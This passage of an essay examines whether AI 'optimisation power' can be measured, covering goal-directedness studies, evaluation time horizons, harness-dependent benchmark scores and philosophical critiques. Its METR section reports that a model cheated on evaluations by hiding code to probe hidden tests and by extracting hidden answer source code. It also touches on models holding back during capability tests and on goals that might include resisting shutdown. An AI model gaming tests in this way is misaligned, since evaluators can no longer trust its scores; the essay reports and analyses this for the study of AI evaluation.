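An observer can also calculate MEG without knowing the goal. For example, someone may suspect that a video recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The observer chooses which variables the goal might concern, calculates MEG for each utility function over those variables and takes the highest value. The mouse effectively has three possible utility functions (liking cheese, disliking it and not caring), and the highest MEG is again 0.19.

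In a larger problem, a computer has to search for the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. They calculated the best way to reach a goal region one to four squares long in each direction, then scored that behaviour twice, once using the actual reward and once using the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

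| Length of the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal region grows, more kinds of behaviour succeed, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming at the goal. The score for the actual reward mostly falls, although it rises slightly at the end. The score from the search stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the region, so a narrower goal that includes only those squares explains its behaviour better. An observer who did not know the reward would attribute the wrong goal to the agent and give it a higher score. In the first row, the search found a lower score than the one for the actual reward, which illustrates why MacDermott and colleagues treat its result only as a lower bound.

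The choice of variables affects the score even more. If the goal may concern the system's own actions, any system that behaves predictably enough gets the maximum score, since an observer can say that it wanted to do what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on the text it produces would be uninformative. If the observer leaves out the variable that the system aims at, the score may be misleadingly low. The score can also change when the system moves to a new environment, and two nearly identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference takes them to different parts of the same environment.

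MEG comes closer than the agent-or-device test to measuring optimisation power, since it is zero when the system cannot affect the outcome and higher when the system hits a smaller target. But its baseline is random action, and its maximum depends on how many decisions the system makes and how many options each one has, so a system that makes a hundred trivial choices can score higher than one that makes a single important choice.

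### Using a capability

Neither method separates failure to pursue a goal from inability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal. They compare what the model achieves with what it would achieve if it used its capabilities fully:

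GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

Each term is an average over many attempts. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres. The model measures blocks well enough to average 18, but it actually averages 17, so its score is 2/3. A second model measures badly and could average only 16, but it achieves that, so it scores 1. On this measure, the second model is more goal-directed even though its towers are shorter on average.

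The numerator is a gain in expected performance over a baseline. Only gains of that kind, measured in an agreed unit, met all six conditions for a measure of optimisation power. But the denominator depends on the model's own capabilities, so dividing by it gives each model a different unit and removes much of what makes one system more powerful than another. Comparisons of optimisation power on this task should therefore use the numerator alone.

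Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing it on parts of the task separately. In the tower task, each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and every measurement had a typical error of 10%, so a careful model would measure several times. They first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a model that made errors of that size for every block and stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. In a second task, the model had to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task added building the towers, with a 20% chance that a move would go wrong and a 20% chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of these steps, including measuring.

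They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 on tasks with three, four or five blocks, running each version 30 times. No model clearly used its capabilities fully on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best possible.

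GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o show the difference between capability and its use. Both were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but they did no better than other models when they also had to choose the towers, so their goal-directedness scores on that task were lower. The models' ranking by goal-directedness stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, it also mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down.

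Long conversations were not the main cause of the poor results, although models often do worse as the text they have to take into account grows. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task within one conversation, and the models generally did better than when left to do the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

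The results depend on a model doing its best on the separate parts. If it also holds back there, the study underestimates its capabilities and gives it too high a score. The study used one simple environment and older models, and it left out reasoning models because they often invented replies from the environment. The consistent order is still some evidence that the score reflects something about the models and not just the tasks, but Everitt and colleagues think establishing this would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

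*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats limited capability as a possible reason why an agent may appear to lack purpose. The study tested an agent's capability, then changed its environment in ways that left the task equally difficult. The agent coped with these changes, but harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. The study then used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for information about the goal. This is a step towards the structural test that Filan wanted. However, a probe can find information that the network does not use, so finding information about the goal does not by itself show that the network is pursuing it.

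Everitt and colleagues scored each model only on the goal in its instructions. A developer may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, and the model could skip measurements to pursue that goal. Its low score for building towers would then be weak evidence of how strongly it pursues goals in general.

### When the model cheats

When METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had to decide which goal to credit (METR, 2026). METR summarises a model's ability at software tasks as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

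METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

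| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, but METR did not consider any of the three results robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

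The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At over 270 hours, it would appear far ahead.

People can agree about every action Sol took and still disagree about its score, because the score depends on the ordering of outcomes. A stolen answer is a failure if the best outcome is working software produced within the rules, but it is as good as any other if the best outcome is a passing mark. Sol may have been steering towards the mark in some runs and towards the software in others. METR also thinks the wording of the task and the prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate is not a fixed trait.

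Even if we assume that Sol was seeking a passing mark, 270 hours is the wrong figure. The horizon rates a task by how long a person would take, presumably without cheating. If an honest solution takes 100 hours but Sol can find the answer in a file in five minutes, counting the run as a success credits Sol with 100 hours of work. A fair test of its ability to get good marks would have to compare it with people who were also trying to cheat. For the purposes of AI risk, counting the run as a failure underrates Sol, because it ignores Sol's ability to steer the test towards an outcome that the testers were trying to prevent.

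A time horizon rates the difficulty of a task, whereas optimisation power measures the rarity of its result. Printing ten million alternating binary digits scores nearly ten million bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but a programmer could do it in minutes, so it would add almost nothing to a time horizon. This partly addresses Legg's complaint that a tiny target can be easy to hit. But a time horizon covers only the kinds of task in the test. METR's were software tasks, so its results do not show how far the same model could steer a negotiation or a company.

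### One model in two harnesses

Sol's score depended on the goal, while a score for OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra depended on what counted as the system. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the aim. The score reflects how many actions a player needs compared with human testers, not just the share of games solved. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported two results for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

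The results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around an AI model that supplies its tools, memory and context. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so that the model can build on its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both with several settings for how much the model reasons:

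| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores used different amounts of reasoning, but with maximum effort in both harnesses, Astra still scored about 36 percentage points higher in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Even with reasoning set to none, it scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The higher headline score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

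OpenAI had found a similar effect with Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move, with only a record of its recent moves and brief notes to help. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the explanation.

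ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, which makes comparisons fair, and ARC Prize thinks that a future AI with general human abilities should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. A widely repeated comparison mistakenly mixed the two, setting Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the outlet had published this comparison. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

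Comparing AI systems with people raises the same problem. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. People normally count memory as part of a person, whereas a language model's memory between requests depends on the software around it. Drawing the boundary to include memory for the human player but not for the AI player may be reasonable when comparing models with each other, but it makes the Standard score a poor guide to whether an AI system can match a person.

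Strictly, optimisation power therefore belongs to the model and its harness together, just as Flint's definition applies to a system together with its surroundings. The model alone can still have a stable property, which is how well it would do in each harness. But the total cannot always be divided between the model and the harness, because how much reasoning helps depends on what the model can remember. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum adds 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one in the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there are already close to the highest possible score.

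The argument about AI risk concerns the systems that people run or could easily assemble. A low score in a minimal harness is weak evidence that a model is harmless, since changing two settings tripled Sol's score. A score near 100% is also limited evidence of power over the world because, as ARC Prize points out, the games have fixed rules and definite endings and do not represent the complexity of real life.

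It is harder to separate a model from its tools when the model makes them itself. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers could not write programs. But Astra wrote those tools, so a test without them leaves out part of what it can do. An estimate of how far such a model could steer the world has to include the tools it could make as well as the ones people give it.

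## What it would mean for optimisation power not to be real

Someone who objects that optimisation power is not real could be making any of six claims:

- The term has no coherent definition, because no quantity could have all the features that its users require.
- The property is relational, so a system's score can change while the system stays exactly the same.
- The property depends on an observer's knowledge, so the score can change when someone learns something and nothing else changes.
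- The property is not projectible, meaning that its value in observed cases gives no help in predicting unobserved ones.
- The score only summarises success after the fact and plays no part in causing it.
- The term covers several quantities with no common scale, so there is often no answer to which of two systems has more.

Some of these can be true while others are false. Velocity, for example, is relational, but we can use it to predict accurately where a car will be in a minute.

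### A coherent definition is not enough

Optimisation power can be defined coherently, unlike "the largest whole number", which cannot be because adding one to any whole number gives a larger one. Once an analyst has chosen the outcomes, the ordering and the baseline, Yudkowsky's formula gives a definite number. The phrase is still ambiguous, since Bostrom uses it for research effort and other writers have proposed rival formulas, so there is reason to say which quantity one means.

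But coherence is easy to achieve. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defined his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. This definition is as precise as that of a centre of gravity, but an engineer can use a lorry's centre of gravity to work out whether the lorry will tip over, while the lost sock centre is useless. Dennett thought that people who want to call some abstract objects real and others bogus should judge them by this kind of usefulness.

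### Velocity

If a woman walks at 5 kilometres an hour towards the front of a train travelling at 200, she is moving at 5 relative to the train and 205 relative to the ground. Neither figure is her velocity in itself, because velocity is a relation between two things. Velocity is still real. The deaths and damage when two cars collide depend on how fast the cars approach each other, and at everyday speeds everyone who measures this gets the same answer.

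McAllister (2026) recounts in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that nineteenth-century physicists believed objects had an absolute velocity through the ether, a medium they thought filled space. Moving a magnet near a wire produces an electric current, and so does moving the wire near the magnet. The physicists thought these were two different phenomena, depending on which object was moving through the ether. But their instruments gave the same readings either way, and in 1905 Einstein concluded that only the relative motion mattered. Physicists then stopped using velocity through the ether but kept relative velocity.

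Optimisation power depends on an ordering, a baseline and the system's surroundings. An objector is right to deny that a system has any optimisation power independently of all three. Suppose two systems did equally well at every goal in every setting, and someone insisted that one had more optimisation power in itself. No observation could support that claim, just as none could support a claim about velocity through the ether.

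Velocity is easier to convert, though. Adding 200 to every speed relative to the train gives the speeds relative to the ground. No such rule exists for baselines. In the drive to the airport, changing the baseline lowered the best ending's score from 3 bits to 1, but the second-best's from 2 to 0.81. An analyst needs both baselines in full to convert the scores. Even so, a better result never scores lower than a worse one on the same ordering, whatever the baseline.

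### Entropy and what an observer knows

Thermodynamic entropy is a closer comparison for the claim that optimisation power depends on what someone knows. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, the physicist Jaynes (1992) imagined a container divided in half by a partition, with argon at the same temperature and pressure on both sides. If someone removes the partition, the gas mixes, but physicists say that its entropy does not change, because putting the partition back restores everything they can measure.

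Now suppose that argon comes in two kinds, identical except that one can pass through "Whifnium", an element nobody has discovered yet. Once physicists have Whifnium, they can separate the two kinds and put one on each side. They will then say that removing the partition increases the entropy by

ΔS = nR ln 2

where n is the amount of gas in moles, R is the gas constant and the two sides are equal. Every atom might follow the same path as in a mixing that took place before the discovery, when physicists would have said that the entropy stayed the same.

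The increase has physical consequences. If the physicists replace the partition with a Whifnium piston, one kind of argon passes through it while the other pushes it along. By adding a second piston, made of an imaginary element that lets only the other kind through, they can extract work equal to the temperature times ΔS. For one mole at room temperature this is about 1,700 joules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person about two and a half metres.

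Jaynes concluded that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same arrangement of atoms without either being wrong. Each counts the arrangements compatible with the quantities they have chosen to measure and control. Earlier, in *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, he gave the example of a crystal of Rochelle salt. One experiment might use its temperature, pressure and volume, and another its temperature, strain and electric polarisation. Asking for the crystal's entropy is meaningless until someone specifies which set of quantities is in use. Jaynes also described the number of arrangements both as the experimenter's ignorance of the exact state and, without referring to anyone's beliefs, as the experimenter's degree of control over it.

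Others have continued to treat entropy as ignorance, as in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle* (2026), which also connects information about mixing gases with the work that people can extract. Neumaier, in *Entropy and knowledge*, disagrees with making entropy depend on knowledge, and holds that two adequate models of the same situation give the same entropy. If so, the old model of argon is inadequate once the pistons are in use. Jaynes would presumably reply that a physicist who doesn't use the pistons can keep the old model and still predict every measurement correctly. On either view, a physicist can be wrong about how much work is available.

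Choosing a baseline for optimisation power is like choosing what to measure and control. The tidying robot's 11 bits depended on how likely the room was to become tidy without it. An owner who does not know that his flatmate tidies up will give the robot too high a score because he is mistaken about what happens in his flat. But the facts do not determine whether he should count every room in the building as similar or only rooms with this mess and this flatmate.

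*Towards Measures of Optimisation* obscures the difference between beliefs and frequencies by introducing the baseline as "our beliefs" about what would happen. If the baseline is a set of beliefs, the score changes whenever those beliefs change. If it is the frequency of each outcome in a specified class of situations, the score depends on the choice of class but not on anyone's opinion. The second interpretation is better for arguments about risk because it lets people discover that their estimate was wrong.

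### Someone who knew everything

Commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued about whether the measure describes the world or only our knowledge of it. Garrett Baker thought it strange that learning how an agent works should make its results less optimised. He objected that an optimisation algorithm would stop being one if its programmer knew where it would end up. Another commenter replied that the measure is of how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. Baker answered that "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer".

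The reply is right, because the baseline leaves the optimiser out. But someone who knew everything would have a different problem when scoring the tidying robot. If physics is deterministic, the exact position of every object and person settles whether the room would become tidy without the robot. The probability of that is therefore either 1, which gives the robot 0 bits, or 0, which gives it infinitely many. Neither score is useful, though the score does not always vanish, as Baker feared it would. To get the 11 bits back, the all-knowing observer would have to count how many rooms in a class of similar ones become tidy without a robot, and could do so more accurately than anyone else.

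Baker also compared the measure to a strange definition of atoms. He imagined a physicist who detects an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. To locate the atom, the physicist looks for the smallest part of the world that, when replaced with random noise, reduces the probability of the hypothesis to zero. Baker doubted that anyone could develop an atomic theory this way.

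This is a fair complaint about using the score to find optimisers, since a score of 11 bits does not show which part of the room does the tidying or how it works. It is less convincing as a reason to call optimisation power unreal. Optimisation is something that a thing does, rather than a thing like an atom, and it can be measured without explaining what produces it, just as a car's speed can be measured without explaining how the engine works.

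The commenter who had defended the measure then compared it with length. Length measures how much of an object there is, but it does not define "object". Similarly, optimisation means that a system's state moves up an ordering, and bits measure how much optimisation occurs. Separating the definition from the measure is useful, but it does not make optimisation as objective as length, because almost any change moves a system up some ordering, and measuring optimisation requires a baseline, while measuring a table does not.

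A third participant objected that length seems to be a property of the world, while optimisation power seems to be a property of our model of it. The same worry applies to entropy. If entropy measures uncertainty, as Jaynes thought, then ice cubes seem to melt because we become more uncertain about their state, which must be wrong.

Jaynes's account does not have this consequence. Ice melts in a warm room because far more arrangements of the atoms count as water in a slightly cooler room than as ice in a warm one. Jaynes calculated that if one state's entropy is higher than another's by the equivalent of one millionth of a calorie at room temperature, it has about e to the power 10¹⁶ times as many arrangements. People choose to describe the ice by quantities such as temperature and volume instead of listing every atom, but everyone who uses the same quantities gets the same number of arrangements,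 and learning more about the ice does not make it melt.

Altair proposed avoiding observers by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of a state. An ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and he considered this a fact about the ice. He suggested that a system is objectively being optimised if the complexity of its state is falling, although he was still working through the mathematics.

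This proposal leaves out the idea that some outcomes are better than others. A vandal who overwrites an archive with zeros makes its state much simpler, while a historian who fills blank pages makes them more complex. The proposal therefore credits the vandal rather than the historian, even if the archive's owners want a history.

It does not remove every choice either. The length of the shortest program depends somewhat on the programming language, and no general method can calculate it. It is also difficult to apply to the whole world. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a short program can work out any state of an isolated system from any other, given the laws and the time between them, so the complexity of the whole system hardly changes. Complexity can fall substantially only in part of the system, such as the water in a freezer, and an analyst has to choose that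 part.

### Real patterns

Dennett's *Real Patterns* contains a better answer to Baker. It starts with pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which makes five black bars. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing any dots that break the pattern is usually shorter. If one dot in a hundred is wrong, an efficient code needs about 73 bits for the exceptions, plus a short description of the bars. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the exceptions need about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the noise has destroyed the pattern and describing the bars saves nothing.

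Dennett counts a pattern as real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Real patterns also help with prediction, since someone who has noticed the bars can bet on the next dot and win more often than by chance. Two people can both win money by using different patterns in the same data. One might use a simple pattern and accept many errors, while the other works harder to find some order in those errors.

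Dennett then considers the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns or stays on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. This rule is the complete physics of the grid. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. It is far quicker to work out the best move and assume that the computer will play it, although this can go wrong because the chess program may be poor or stray cells may break the computer.

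The chess player is still there for an observer who knows the rule and the state of every cell. That observer has a second, perfectly reliable way to predict the moves, but the short description still predicts them too. The same is true of an optimiser that someone understands completely.

By Dennett's test, a system's goal and optimisation power are a real pattern if using them shortens the record of what happens, as it did for the stranger who drove to the same place every morning. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, in which a short program must be able to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. This helps to exclude goals invented to fit the result.

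Dennett did not think there is always one correct pattern. He imagined two people who use different accounts of what a woman believes and wants. They predict her behaviour equally well over the long run but disagree about a life-or-death decision. Even if one turns out to be right about that decision, there may be no deeper fact about which account describes her real beliefs. This matters for AI because two accounts of a system's goals might both fit thousands of ordinary tasks and differ only on whether it would resist being switched off.

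McAllister objects that neither compression nor prediction can separate real patterns from bogus ones. Any data set is the sum of any pattern you choose and a remainder, which you can call noise. In measurements of sea height, oceanographers find a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, differences of around 150 metres due to uneven gravity, and a difference of about 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama Canal. An oceanographer studying one of these treats the others as noise, although each has a cause.

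His argument against compression supposes that a real cause produces a pattern, and that this pattern gives the shortest description of an experiment's results. By changing the other causes, an experimenter could produce new results for which a bogus pattern gives the shortest description, even though the original cause would still be there. Against prediction, he argues that if a pattern fits new data less well than old data, this only shows that the noise is greater than people thought, and that any limit on how much noise a real pattern may have would be arbitrary. He concludes that all patterns are equally real.

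McAllister is right that a single set of results can mislead. If roadworks send every car in a city to the airport, assuming that a driver wants to go there no longer shortens the record of where he ends up, even though he drives as well as before. The test for optimisation power should therefore cover varied conditions. McAllister's argument against prediction is weaker. Dennett's standard is that a pattern must predict better than chance. That limit is not arbitrary, because someone who bets on a pattern that predicts no better than chance will stop making money. If all patterns are real in McAllister's sense, then optimisation power and a gambler's lucky streak are both real.

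### Luck and skill

If 1,024 people each call ten coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right. This is a 10-bit result, but on the next ten tosses the winner will get about five right. Luck has a coherent definition, and people can measure it in bits, but it is not projectible, meaning that past luck does not predict future luck. By contrast, a chess program that wins nine games out of ten against a strong opponent will probably win most of the next ten.

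Optimisation power is projectible over some ranges and not others. Stockfish's past games are an excellent guide to its future games, but not to whether it could plan a route. Everitt and colleagues found a fairly stable ranking of language models, but it covered only tasks with blocks. An objector therefore has to specify the range over which optimisation power is not projectible.

### Fitness and the dormitive virtue

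Biologists have had to answer the charge that "fitness" only summarises success after the fact. If the fittest animals are defined as the ones that leave the most offspring, then saying that the fittest survive is circular. A common defence is that fitness is a propensity, meaning the number of offspring that animals of a certain type would leave on average in a certain environment. Two genetically identical rabbits in the same field have the same fitness, even if lightning kills one of them before it breeds.

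The criticism is fair when it concerns the score for a single outcome, which may be due to luck. But the average a driver would score over many drives is a propensity, and it can be high even on a day when a burst tyre ruins the journey.

Even if a propensity is real, it may not explain anything. In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to make people sleep. "The machine won because it had more optimisation power" is the same kind of explanation, because it does not give the mechanism. The candidate's answer is still somewhat informative, because it implies that the opium, rather than the late hour, made a patient sleep, and that another dose would do so again. This is useful to a patient who has to drive home, even without the chemistry.

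Dennett went further and argued that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power. A restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what the sign means to passers-by affects the crowd more reliably than changing its colour. By this test, optimisation power is a cause if changing it while keeping the task and surroundings fixed would change the result. Nobody can adjust optimisation power directly, but a programmer might make a chess program search further ahead, and the program would then win more games. The deeper search is the mechanism, and "more optimisation power" describes what it has in common with any other change that would have the same effect.

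### Horsepower

Optimisation power could be a real property even though natural selection and chess programs work in different ways. A horse, a steam engine and an electric motor also work in different ways, but each can supply one horsepower, which is about 746 watts, or enough to lift 76 kilograms by one metre every second.

Horsepower has an advantage, however, because mechanical work is interchangeable. A gearbox can trade speed for force, and the same motor can pump water or saw wood, so engineers can measure all these outputs on one scale. A program that scores 20 bits at chess cannot convert them into 20 bits of persuasion. Money makes some exchange possible, since a system that earns a lot can hire people to do what it does badly, but some things cannot be bought. The claim that optimisation power is several quantities with no common scale is therefore largely true.

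### Which claims would weaken an argument about danger

If optimisation power had no coherent definition, an argument that a machine will have more of it than humanity would prove nothing as it stood. But it might be easy to repair the argument by listing the things the machine does better than people, such as finding flaws in software or raising money, and giving the same warning without the term.

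An argument about danger can accept that optimisation power is relational. The danger a machine poses to people depends on what it can do in their surroundings and against their resistance, just as the danger a car poses to a pedestrian depends on its velocity relative to him. But a score from one setting may not hold in another.

It is not very reassuring either if optimisation power depends on what the observer knows. In Jaynes's example, an observer who does not know about the two kinds of argon sees heat turn entirely into work, apparently breaking the second law of thermodynamics. This happens because a better-informed experimenter controls something the observer has not thought of. People who assess a machine by considering only the methods they know about could be surprised in the same way.

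Optimisation power could be a reliable sign of danger without causing it, just as a falling barometer signals a storm without causing it. The warning would still stand, but people would have to look elsewhere for a way to prevent the harm. If optimisation power only recorded past success, it would not be projectible, meaning that it would not support predictions about new cases, and it would be useless as a warning.

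The lack of a common scale would weaken the comparison between a machine and a civilisation. If the machine were better at engineering and people were better at persuasion, we could not tell from their total scores who would win a conflict. The comparison would still hold if the machine were better at everything that mattered in the conflict, or at one thing that was enough to decide it.

The argument that AI is dangerous would be weakened most if optimisation power turned out not to be projectible across the tasks that determine who controls the future, meaning that performance on some tasks did not predict performance on others. People who make the argument have to infer what future systems could do in untested situations, and they could not base that inference on past successes. But a machine's poor test results would not show that people could control it, because past failures would not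 predict future ones either.

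## Critics who deny that intelligence is real, and whether their denial carries over

Critics of AI risk arguments seldom mention optimisation power. They usually attack "intelligence" instead, for different reasons. Kevin Kelly and Steven Pinker deny that it is a single quantity that a machine could have more and more of. François Chollet denied that it exists apart from a body, an environment and a set of tools. Venkatesh Rao thinks the word is too confused to support any fear, and Milton Mueller denies that broad ability, independent goals and power over people go together. Replacing "intelligence" with "optimisation power" helps answer some of these objections but not others.

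### One quantity or many

Kelly (2017), who helped to found the magazine *Wired*, listed five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and answered each with a "heresy". One is that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version on his blog The Technium, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. A calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

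Kelly doesn't think that humans have general-purpose minds either. He sees human thinking as a specialised mixture that evolved to keep our species alive. He expects a mind built to do everything to resemble a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. The New Atlantis praised the essay and described the belief he attacks, that intelligence is one unified thing, as "false reification".

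He has kept to this view. In a later post on The Technium, he compares intelligence to a chemical compound made of perhaps dozens or hundreds of uncatalogued elements, such as spatial awareness and long-term memory. The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* proposes three rough groups for now: reasoning from knowledge, a sense of the physical world, and continuous memory and learning. He credits language models with "a type of super-smartness", but only in reasoning from knowledge.

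Pinker, a psychologist, makes a similar complaint in an email exchange that the writer Richard Hanania published as *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*. He thinks that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a magic ingredient that would, in sufficient quantity, bring "omniscience and omnipotence". He sees it as a device that computes particular useful outputs from particular inputs. If so, improving the device for one job need not make it better at another.

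*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts for the sake of argument that intelligence has many dimensions. Playing center field in baseball also takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every major-league center fielder is better at it than the man who wrote the reply, because each beats him at every one of those skills. A commenter objected that everyone knows roughly which skills a center fielder needs and how to measure them, but nobody has such a list for intelligence.

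The commenter is right that the list is missing, but one clear case is enough for the reply to refute Kelly's claim that the comparison is meaningless. The reply does not refute Kelly's forecast that machines will exceed people in many dimensions but no single machine will do everything better. He notes that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

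Kelly's trade-off between breadth and quality is less reassuring than it sounds. As he grants, machines as a class can outrun and outlift anyone. Horses lost most of their work to cars, tractors and railways, though none of these could do everything a horse did. The trade-off also applies mainly to machines of the same cost. A decathlete loses to specialists in each event but still beats nearly everyone else in all ten. However, a group of specialised machines threatens people's control of the future only if the machines act together or someone directs them, and Kelly could reasonably ask for evidence that either will happen.

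*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, including Filan, parodies the denials by "proving" that no machine will ever be larger than a human. One of its arguments is that nobody can say whether "larger" means taller, heavier or greater in volume. A lorry is larger than a person on all three measures, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. Another is that a person and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone, which is true but doesn't stop the machine from being larger than the person. The parody is effective against the charge that "intelligence" is meaningless. It is less effective against Kelly's forecast, because making a lorry longer, wider and taller must increase its volume, while a machine that gets better at chess need not get better at persuasion.

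Kelly's claim that there may be little room above human ability is weaker. He asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit. Chess programs now play far better than any human, which is such evidence, at least for chess. He also reported in 2017 that the experts he consulted had no measure of machine intelligence and that only the resources going into AI were growing exponentially. Researchers have since developed partial measures of AI capabilities, such as METR's time horizon, so he can no longer rely on the lack of any measure.

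### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

The blogger Scott Alexander defended intelligence as an ordinary, fuzzy concept in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He thinks concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and countless other things. These claims tend to be true or false together, so one word can stand for all of them. The word is still useful even though it's unclear who is stronger if Tyson would win at boxing and Arnold Schwarzenegger at lifting weights.

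Alexander also says the concept of "strength" would be worthless if arm strength had no correlation with grip strength and neither had any with winning fights. Intelligence passes the equivalent test among people. According to Alexander, verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The grip strengths of a person's two hands have a correlation of 0.76.

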